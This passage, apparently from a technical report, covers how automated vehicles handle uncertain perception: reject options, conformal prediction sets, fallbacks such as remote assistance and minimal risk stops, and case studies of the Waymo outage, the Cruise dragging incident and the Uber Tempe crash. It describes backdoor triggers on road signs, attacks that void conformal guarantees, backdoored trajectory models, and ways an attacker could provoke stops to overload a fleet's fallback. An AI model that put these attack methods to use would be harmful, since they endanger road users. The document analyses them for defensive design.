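The shares don't need to be accurate for this to work. With the same costs, stopping in town has the lowest expected cost if more than about 7% of these flags are real, and the fallback has the lowest on the motorway if more than about 18% are. How many flags are real depends on how common attacks are, which is hard to know. The 60% is also unreliable, because an attacker who knew that cars stop at flagged signs in town could put stickers on speed-limit signs there, lowering the share of stop signs among attacked signs.

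Location can also supply information. If a classifier learned from images in which 30% of the signs were stop signs, but 60% of the signs at junctions like this one are, its probabilities are too low. Elkan proves a formula for correcting them. If *p* is the old probability, *b* the old share and *b*′ the new one, the corrected probability is

*p*′ = *b*′(*p* − *pb*) / (*b* − *pb* + *b*′*p* − *bb*′).

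With *p* = 0.2, *b* = 0.3 and *b*′ = 0.6, the formula gives 0.47. It assumes that only the mix of signs has changed and that stop signs at these junctions look like stop signs anywhere else. This is reasonable if the flag is false, but it fails in a real attack because the backdoored network responds differently to a stop sign with a trigger than to the stop signs in its training images.

A corrector could also provide a probability, if someone has measured how often its labels are right on attacked images. Suppose the corrector labels a sign "speed limit", that this label is right 90% of the time, and that the sign is otherwise a stop sign. In the town example, driving on has an expected cost of 10 and stopping has an expected cost of 9, so the car should stop despite the label. The label would have to be right more than about 91% of the time for driving on to be the better choice. On the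 motorway, 90% is enough, because driving on has an expected cost of 10 and the fallback has an expected cost of 15. The recovered label, like the original one, is therefore not enough to determine what the car should do. The 90% figure applies only to attacks like those in the test.

If none of these sources is available, the designer can look for an action whose worst outcome is tolerable. In town this is stopping, which has a maximum cost of 10, and on the motorway it is the fallback, which has a maximum cost of 15. An attack on the classifier can't raise these maximums, but it can make the car take these actions often, and the costs add up.

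### How far real classifiers fall short of the ideal

Even without an attacker, abstention works less well than Chow's rule suggests. Rabanser and Papernot give a formula for the best possible accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on a share *a* of all inputs and must label a share *k*. With a perfect ranking, its accuracy on the inputs it labels would be 100% if *k* is at most *a*, and *a*/*k* if *k* is larger.

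They trace the gap between this limit and real accuracy to ambiguous inputs, badly ordered scores, and three other sources. The network may be too simple for the task, and the designers may have too few test images to set the threshold precisely. The third source combines imperfect training with differences between the training data and the inputs the system receives in use, and would presumably include attacks.

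On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the most effective remedy Rabanser and Papernot tried was to train five networks separately and average their outputs. Calibration did little to close the gap, but it can still be useful for a car. Rabanser and Papernot compare classifiers at a fixed coverage, where only the order of the inputs matters, whereas Chow's rule compares each probability with a fixed threshold. Suppose that labels with a score of 0.90 are right only 70% of the time, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. An uncalibrated classifier accepts those inputs, at an average cost of 0.3 each. Calibration lowers their scores to 0.70, so the classifier rejects them, although the order of the inputs hasn't changed.

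The gap widened under unfamiliar conditions. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on photographs with increasingly severe distortions, and on tissue images from a hospital system not represented in the training data. The further the images departed from the training data, the further accuracy fell below the ideal, and they describe the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong". Inácio and colleagues found a similar pattern in forecasting when they trained a model to predict which forecasts would have large errors. The correlation between predicted and actual error ranks was between 0.71 and 0.90 on the kind of data the model had learned from. It was lower on new collections of data, but recovered substantially after the model had learned from 30% of the new cases.

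According to Doku's *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), raising the confidence threshold reliably improves accuracy provided there are no "inversion zones", which are ranges of confidence in which the system is right more often than it is above them. Signs stickered to fool the classifier can create such a zone. For example, a classifier might score 50 ordinary signs above 0.90 and get them all right, score 40 between 0.80 and 0.90 and get 38 right, and score ten stickered signs at 0.95 and get them all wrong. With a threshold of 0.80, it is right on 88 of 100. Raising the threshold to 0.90 discards 38 correct labels and two wrong ones but keeps all ten errors on stickered signs, so accuracy falls to 50 of 60, or 83%.

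Doku tested the idea on film recommendations, online shopping and sorting hospital patients. When the uncertainty came from missing data, such as a new user with few ratings, a stricter threshold almost always improved accuracy. The results were worse when the uncertainty came from changes over time. In the film data, when confidence was based on the number of past ratings, a stricter threshold reduced accuracy in three cases, the same number as when rejecting at random. Using disagreement between several models, or information about how recent the ratings were, reduced the number of such cases to one or two. An attack seems closer to a change over time than to missing data, since the classifier has seen plenty of stop signs but the one in front of it has changed.

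Doku also reports results for a common kind of detector, a model trained to recognise exceptional cases, meaning those in which the main system made large errors. These models scored 0.71 on the training data but only 0.61 to 0.62 on data from changed conditions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exceptions were unusual film ratings rather than attacks, so a detector for triggers might generalise better, but someone would have to test it under changed conditions.

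Classifiers with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of abstention. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, compared 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, with a clinician reviewing the answers each system was least sure of. Without review, two of the systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases (294) and the second 29.6% (222). The slightly more accurate system was worse at identifying its own errors, so a hospital that chose it for its accuracy would pay for 72 more reviews.

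All of these measurements count all errors equally. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this and say unequal costs would require a more general version of their formula. If a classifier makes nine errors at 95% coverage, its selective risk is the same whether they are all needless stops or all missed stop signs, but with the costs in the town example, the total is 90 in the first case and 900 in the second.

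## What a vehicle does when its classifier gives no answer

The town and motorway examples treated the fallback as a single action with an invented penalty. Real automated vehicles can slow down or stop, hand control to a driver, ask a remote assistant for advice or switch to a simpler controller. The harm from a missing label depends on which of these fallbacks is available, how long it takes and how many other vehicles need it at the same time.

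### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip, a person or the driving system may bring it to a minimal risk condition. The usual definition comes from J3016, SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition describes a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request, while at level 4 the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help.

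European Union Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, has a similar definition, a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while a driver sits ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the car slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate takes about 35 metres from 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, and about 163 metres from 130 km/h, which a later amendment allows.

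A stopped vehicle may still be in a bad place. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar, reports having pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to SAE's concept of a "minimal risk condition". Smith argues that a vehicle that pauses in an active lane to await advice, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, however its maker describes it. Smith also warns that SAE's term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term.

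### Slowing and stopping

A flag from a detector can trigger a stop directly. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for driving systems in which one network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Such a system never labels road signs, so a corrector would have no label to repair. The paper suggests a "safe halt" as one response when the detector finds that someone has tampered with the images, but its experiments, all in simulation, test only the attacks and the detector, not the halt.

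Stopping gently from 50 km/h, as in the earlier example, takes 4.6 seconds. It is a poor choice if the car would come to rest on a tram line, in a junction or in front of a fire station. Pulling over to the kerb avoids some of these problems, but the car has to keep moving, and the software must know what is around the car to do that safely.

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that the manoeuvre itself can do harm. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

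Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. According to their reports, published in January 2024, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of the lane after a side impact. If it had classified the collision correctly, the car would have stayed where it was. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change this response. Regulators took away Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

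The Cruise case is relevant to any plan to replace a doubtful label with a safe default, even though the software didn't abstain and nobody had attacked it. The car had two defaults, staying put and pulling over, and needed a correct classification to choose between them. Always staying put would have avoided this injury, but it would also leave cars standing in traffic after every minor scrape, which is presumably why Cruise had programmed them to move.

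### Handing control to a driver

In a car with a driver, the system can ask the driver to take over when it approaches conditions it can't manage. Under Regulation 157, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins its stopping manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in that time. The software has to keep driving competently for that whole distance, so it still needs to read the signs along the way.

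*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected measurements from 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 50 km/h and requests a handover when it first sees a doubtful stop sign 50 metres away. After 2.72 seconds it has travelled 38 metres, and the driver must brake about as hard as the tyres allow to stop in the remaining 12.

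Many takeover experiments use emergencies, which encourage drivers to hurry. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) instead asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at about 110 km/h with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The typical time was about four and a half seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about six for those who were reading. A system that allowed only the average time would hand control to some drivers long before they were ready. Drivers may also need longer to understand the traffic than to take the controls, which is all these times measure.

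Handing over to the driver works better when the system can predict the difficulty well in advance, as with the end of a mapped motorway. It works poorly when the classifier flags a road sign, because the flag can't appear before the camera can see the sign. A robotaxi with no driver can't use this option.

### Asking a remote assistant

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people who can help the vehicles remotely. Waymo calls them fleet response agents. When a car's software can't determine with confidence how to proceed, it automatically contacts the remote team. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the agent then sends the car a signal about the safest action without taking control of it, and the car typically drives on by itself.

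A car that asks a remote person for advice is abstaining with a human fallback, much like the clinic that refers a poor photograph to an eye doctor. Both need time for the person to answer, so remote advice is mainly useful to a car that has already stopped or can stop safely. Waymo says answers usually arrive promptly. California's regulators count a stop as a "stoppage event" if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the vehicle can't proceed without outside help.

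Smith lists several ways the arrangement could fail. The wireless network may be down. The vehicle's software may reject everything the assistant recommends. More requests may also arrive than the assistants can answer, and a poor system for sorting and assigning them can then cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Smith offered these as guesses in the days after the San Francisco outage, before Waymo had published its explanation.

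### Switching to a simpler controller

A vehicle can also carry a second, simpler controller that its engineers understand well enough to trust. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the general design. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions, and a monitor switches control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover. The taxiing aircraft described earlier used this kind of fallback.

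Because software makes the switch, it can take a small fraction of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. The timing of the trigger matters far more. If the backup controller brakes gently and needs 32 metres to stop, a monitor that switches to it 20 metres before the line has switched too late, even though the backup works as designed.

A simple controller often lacks the information that made the complex one necessary. One that only keeps to its lane and brakes for obstacles would drive past a stop sign at an empty junction. It may also depend on the same camera as the main controller, in which case an attack on the camera disables both. Sahu and colleagues assumed that their simulated attacker disturbed the cameras but not the laser scanners, radar or satellite positioning. A backup that uses those other sensors could keep working during such an attack,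 though it would still need a rule for junctions.

### The San Francisco outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. That evening, stationary Waymo cars with blinking hazard lights blocked junctions in several parts of the city while they waited for people to confirm that they could go. No attacker was involved, and no detector had flagged a suspicious input.

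When a traffic light is dark, the established default is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, and Waymo designed its cars to do this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage, but that a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check" before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars. During the outage, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the cars kept waiting.

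The times below come from the account Waymo (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January, the city's response in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and which appear in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo's systems detect the first dark signals |
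| 14:20 | The first fire crew to reach the burning substation finds a Waymo car in the way and has to move it |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 16:00 | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its service is still running |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
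| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is keeping a fire crew from a burning building |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the same fire |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars |
| 20:24 | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the retrievals at 63 or more. (Its account also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure in Waymo's filing is a number of stops.)

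The total overstates the problem at dark signals because it includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion or behind other stationary vehicles. Even if all these stops had been at dark signals, the cars would still have crossed more than three-quarters of the 7,000 signals without a two-minute wait. The system therefore did fairly well as a classifier with a reject option. But a city can't judge it by coverage alone, because one car waiting in a narrow street can hold up everyone behind it.

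The city's records show some of the harm. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one automated vehicle. In seven, immobilised Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785.

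These figures are incomplete because staff were too busy to record everything. They may also include effects of the outage itself, which SFMTA admits can be hard to separate from those of the stalled cars. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while the city documented at least four in which they moved automated vehicles. The backlog also doesn't easily explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before requests surged.

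Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the hotline records better, though those records concern a different queue. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covered the company's silence on the details in early January. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyers claimed the stoppage figures were confidential, but the company released them three weeks later.

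In an interview that Fortune (2025) published two days after the outage, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He told reporters that it didn't look like a failure of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The hotline record supports his point about the shortage of capacity. The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

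The software was still partly to blame, because engineers had written it to make a car wait at a junction until someone replied, with no limit on the wait that accounted for the length of the queue. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case", since California often loses power.

### Waymo's remedy

Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout. Cars that receive this information cross dark junctions "more decisively", in Waymo's words. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's director of product management said that the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights during a regional outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

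This amounts to abstaining less. In most cases the cars had already recognised the dark signal but lacked permission to act on it, so no method for recovering labels would have helped. News of a regional outage makes it much more likely that an unlit signal is dark because of a power failure, so a car with that information can reasonably need less confirmation.

The change's effect on safety depends on how often an assistant used to tell a car not to cross. If nearly every answer was "go", the checks took a lot of time and prevented little. If one answer in fifty was "wait", then without the checks, about 20 cars in 1,000 doubtful crossings would go when a person would have stopped them. Waymo doesn't give this figure in its blog post or its filing, though it points out in the filing that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the assistant's help was necessary.

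Waymo conceded at the March hearing that it "did not perform well" in its communication with the city, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Its representatives declined to tell supervisors the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. An outsider would need those figures to judge whether the fallback could cope with another outage.

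### What the regulators did

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether robotaxis may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. Both agencies looked into the outage.

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They require companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can send an electronic order that closes an area to automated vehicles, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving it. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles. The emergency provisions have been in force since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

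Answering in 30 seconds instead of 53 minutes would have been a large improvement. An order to leave is less certain to help, because a car that is waiting for confirmation, or is stuck behind one that is, may not be able to obey within two minutes. The department's summary mentions qualifications and training for remote staff but no minimum number of staff per vehicle. San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, which would be closer to such a minimum, and for companies to test those plans in exercises with the city.

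The commission dealt with the outage more indirectly. San Diego's public transport agency cited it in a protest against Waymo's expansion to new parts of the state, arguing that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys. Staff approved the expansion in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, dated 14 August 2026, and ruled the protest out of scope because safe operation on the road is the department's responsibility. However, they had asked Waymo in May for more information on how it protects riders during major disruptions. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether Waymo was at fault in the December outage.

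In November 2026 the department ordered Waymo off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), so the order was not a ruling on the outage. That month Waymo cars also caused traffic backups during flooding in San Francisco. When more storms approached, the company withdrew its whole service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026). Withdrawing every car before trouble starts is close to what Koopman had recommended. It is also the most complete form of abstention, and people who rely on the service have to find another way to travel.

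### When many vehicles abstain at once

A simple calculation shows why a fallback that works every day can fail within an hour. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road, each car requests advice once an hour on average, at random times, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer. (These figures are invented because Waymo hasn't published its own.) About 13 requests arrive each minute, which keeps between six and seven assistants busy. With 15 assistants, the company can answer 30 requests a minute, and fewer than one request in a hundred has to wait.

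Now the traffic lights fail, and each moving car requests advice every 10 minutes instead of every hour. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute to a team that can answer 30. The queue grows until 500 cars are standing still and the 300 still moving send only 30 requests a minute. Each car then waits about 17 minutes for an answer, because 30 cars leave the queue each minute.

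Spare capacity of more than 100% was enough as long as the cars had unrelated problems, because hundreds of them were very unlikely to need help in the same few minutes by chance. An outage gives them all the same problem, as does a snowstorm that covers the signs or a software update that makes the detector oversensitive. Testing one car at a time can't reveal this weakness, however many kilometres it drives.

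The situation can be worse than the calculation suggests, because waiting cars block each other. Smith noticed this happening to some of the robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco. When an assistant tells a car to go, the car still can't move if the one in front is waiting for its own answer. Clearing such a jam requires answering the requests in the right order, which is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle separately.

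When a car asks for advice, the cost of abstaining in Chow's rule depends on how many others are already in the queue. Asking takes about 30 seconds when 15 assistants are free. With 500 cars waiting, it takes 17 minutes and delays every car that asks later. A car that received the queue length could raise its cost of abstaining to match and cross more junctions without asking. Waymo's blackout signal has a similar effect, although a person has to recognise the outage first.

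More staff would also help, but a company would need 40 assistants to keep up during the outage in this example and fewer than seven on an average day. Cummings has called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Companies could instead take cars off the road early, as Koopman suggests, or give them a default action they can carry out without advice, such as leaving the junction and parking.

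### Stops that someone provokes

If a flag makes a car stop, anyone who can trigger a flag can stop the car. The research on availability attacks described earlier made the same point about handovers to a driver. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco who objected to robotaxis repeatedly immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which took no technical knowledge. They were exploiting the cars' cautious response to an unexpected situation rather than trying to make the software misread anything.

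More sophisticated interference could have the same result. Sahu and colleagues simulated attacks that blurred the camera image, distorted it with electromagnetic interference or added objects that weren't there. In the worst case, the attacks reduced a driving system's score by 99%. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Disturbing only some of the images was enough to cause serious failures. If such a system halted whenever the detector recognised an attack, the attack would stop the car instead of crashing it. That would be much better for the passengers, but the attacker could still decide where the car stops.

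A single altered sign can also overload a shared fallback, because every car in the fleet runs the same software and is likely to react in the same way. If 800 cars each pass one sign a minute and the detector flags 1% of ordinary signs, it produces eight false flags a minute. If a remote assistant needs 30 seconds for each flag, four assistants can just keep up. An attacker then puts a sticker on one sign that ten of the cars pass every minute. The detector correctly flags the altered sign each time, so the total rises from eight flags a minute to 18, and the company needs nine assistants instead of four.

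The company could reduce the load by having an assistant examine the sign once and sending the answer to every car that approaches it. The attacker's ten requests a minute would then become one request in total. But if the assistant mistakes the stickered sign for a speed limit, all the cars will drive past it, whereas separate assistants might have disagreed. California's electronic orders to clear an area raise a similar concern, because a forged order could empty a street of robotaxis unless the company checks who sent it.

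An attacker who makes a car stop usually does less harm than one who makes it misclassify what it sees, so designers have good reason to accept some unnecessary stops. This advantage is smaller when the stopped car blocks an ambulance, or when the attacker can stop hundreds of cars with one sticker.

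## Acting safely on less than a full label

When a car's classifier can't assign a single label, the car may still have enough information to choose an action without stopping in the road or waiting for remote help. For example, the classifier may have narrowed a sign down to two possibilities, or the car may have detected something the size of a person moving towards its lane.

### Prediction sets

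A prediction set is a list of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The usual way to make one is conformal prediction, which works with any classifier. It needs a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples that the classifier didn't learn from. A simple version, which *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses, compares the classifier's scores with a threshold:

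1. Run the classifier on *n* calibration examples and record the score it gives to each example's true label.
2. Choose a miss rate *α*, the share of prediction sets that may leave out the true label.
3. Sort the recorded scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position *α*(*n* + 1), rounded down. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new input, list every label that scores at or above the threshold.

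Suppose the calibration set has 19 road signs and the miss rate is 10%. The position is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so if the lowest three scores for true labels are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.41, the threshold is the second of these, 0.22. A new sign that scores 0.60 for stop, 0.30 for speed limit and 0.10 for warning gets the set {stop, speed limit}. A clearer sign that scores 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets {stop}. A blurred one that scores 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets all three labels, which is no more useful than an abstention.

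The guarantee depends on the new sign being exchangeable with the 19 calibration signs, which means that the 20 signs were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new sign's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The set leaves out the true label only if its score is below 0.22, which would make it one of the two lowest. The probability of that is 2/20, or 10%.

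This argument holds even if the scores aren't real probabilities or the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier will produce long lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026), which applies the method to outlining objects in images, warns that the method can certify a model's limits but can't overcome them.

The 10% is also an average over all inputs. If a tenth of all signs are stop signs, the sets could leave out the true label for every stop sign, include it for every other sign, and still meet the target. A guarantee for each input would be better, but Wang and Dobriban note in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) that this is generally impossible when inputs vary continuously, as photographs do.

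### How an attack breaks the guarantee

A sign that someone has altered to fool the classifier isn't exchangeable with ordinary calibration signs. The stop sign with a Post-it in *BadNets* scored 0.95 for speed limit, leaving at most 0.05 for "stop". With the threshold of 0.22, its prediction set would be {speed limit}, which omits the true label. Because the set has only one label, the car would treat this as one of its most certain readings.

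*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes this failure and its opposite, in which the attacker keeps the true label in the set but makes the set much larger. If the attacker spreads the scores evenly over the three labels, the set contains all three and gives the car no information about the sign. A shift in the data, such as the first snow of winter, can also void the guarantee without any attacker.

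*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports that ordinary prediction sets failed to maintain their coverage when calibrated on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and tested on adversarial ones. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues had demonstrated this problem in 2022 and proposed a remedy that combines random noise with a modified threshold.

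Remedies of this kind have to allow for how far an attack can move a score. If no permitted alteration can lower a score by more than 0.10, the designer can lower the threshold from 0.22 to 0.12. The 90% guarantee then holds for altered signs too, but the lists get longer. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) say in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that on large problems, earlier methods gave lists that were too long or took too much computing to be practical. They use networks designed so that a small change in the input can only cause a small change in the output, and report shorter lists and faster computation on datasets as large as ImageNet.

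These guarantees cover alterations up to a fixed size. To keep "stop" in the set for the stickered sign, the designer of the example classifier would need a threshold of 0.05 or lower. At that threshold, many ordinary signs would get two or three labels.

### Choosing an action from a set

Wang and Dobriban give a rule for deciding what to do with a prediction set. For each action, it finds the worst cost among the labels in the set and the worst cost among those outside it. If the outside cost is higher, the rule adds a share of the difference:

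worst expected cost = inside cost + *α* × (outside cost − inside cost)

The car then takes the action with the lowest result. The rule assumes that the true label is outside the set with probability at most *α* and that everything else about the sign is as unfavourable as possible.

In the earlier town example, driving past a stop sign has a loss of 100, a needless stop has a loss of 10, and the fallback has a loss of 15. If the set is {stop, speed limit} and no other sign is possible, the rule picks the action with the lowest worst-case loss, which again means stopping in town and using the fallback on the motorway.

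If the set is only {speed limit} and the miss rate is 10%, driving on in town has a worst-case expected loss of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Stopping also has a loss of 10, so the two actions are equally good. With a 5% miss rate, driving on has a worst-case expected loss of 5 and is better. An earlier rule by Kiyani and colleagues uses only the labels inside the set, so it would assign driving on a loss of 0 whatever the miss rate.

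Wang and Dobriban compared the rules on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses. The actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. When they made the penalty for severe errors ten times as large, the earlier rule did much worse at high miss rates. Their full method, which also accounts for the penalties when choosing the sets, almost eliminated the worst errors.

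They also ran what they call a "toy" driving experiment on photographs from BDD100K, a collection of road scenes. A standard object detector supplied probabilities for three facts about each scene: whether a person or vehicle was close ahead, whether a vehicle was close on the left, and whether one was close on the right. These facts give eight possible states, and the software chose an action based on a set of these states. Over 20 random splits of the data, the new method matched or beat the alternatives on average loss at every miss rate. When both rules used the same ordinary prediction sets, the new one was better at miss rates of about 3% and above. The software did not drive a car, and none of the eight states involved a sign or an attack.

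The miss rate from calibration no longer applies to a flagged sign, but a designer can put a larger miss rate into the formula. With the 32.5% estimated earlier from the record of past flags, the formula leads to the same actions as the earlier calculation.

### Coarser labels

In the driving experiment, a person and a vehicle close ahead count as the same, because the car shouldn't hit either. Grouping labels this way can also let a classifier answer when it would otherwise reject an input. Suppose it gives an object a probability of 0.45 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian, 0.10 for car and 0.05 for roadside post. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, Chow's rule requires a probability of at least 0.8, which no single label reaches. But the first three add up to 0.95, so the classifier can safely answer "road user".

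A coarse label is useful if the same action suits everything it covers. A car can slow down and leave room whether the object is a cyclist or a pedestrian. "Road sign" is much less useful, since it covers both an instruction to stop and permission to drive at 80.

Coarse labels also make some attacks harmless. Changing "cyclist" to "pedestrian" achieves little if the software only uses "road user". But if an attacker makes the classifier treat a person as part of the background, both the fine label and the coarse one are wrong.

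### Detecting obstacles with no class at all

Software can also find obstacles without classifying them. A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time the light takes to return. If several pulses reflect from a group of points above the road surface, something is probably there, and its position and size are enough to steer around it. The software can estimate the object's speed and direction by comparing successive scans.

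Engineers can also use conformal calibration on such measurements. It then gives a margin of error instead of a list of labels, and the true value should fall within that margin of the measurement with a chosen probability. If the lidar measures a wall 1 metre away and the margin is 10 centimetres, the car plans for a wall at 90 centimetres.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests this approach on a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar. The method calculates error margins that vary with the car's position and direction, then uses them to work out, with 95% confidence, every state the car could reach. If none of those states is a collision, the car is safe at that level of confidence. The set of reachable states was smaller than with margins that depended only on time, so the method could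 confirm safety in more cases.

The movements of other vehicles are harder to bound, because a driver may do several different things. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) predicts a region that should contain a vehicle's future position. The paper set the miss rate to 5% and repeated the calibration 500 times. The prediction errors fell into three clusters, and a single ellipse around all three also contained a lot of empty road. In one setting, the best single-ellipse method had an average volume of 5.64. Using a separate ellipse for each cluster reduced the volume to 2.76 in the best case. Smaller regions leave the car more room to drive, with the same guarantee.

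An even simpler output is the chance of staying safe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) estimates this chance directly from camera images and uses conformal calibration to put a margin around the estimate. The test systems include a simulated racing car, which is safe while it stays on the track, and a simulated "donkey car", which is safe while it keeps to the right-hand lane. The experimenters chose simulation partly because recordings of real driving contain very few safety violations to learn from.

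A model that doesn't use class labels can still contain a backdoor. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that predicts where vehicles will go. The trigger can be another vehicle's behavior, and it made the model predict a much shorter path or a change of direction. A car that relied on such predictions could brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should.

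### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists how the software classified her and the paths it predicted for her.

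| Seconds before impact | Classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
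| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; declares an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

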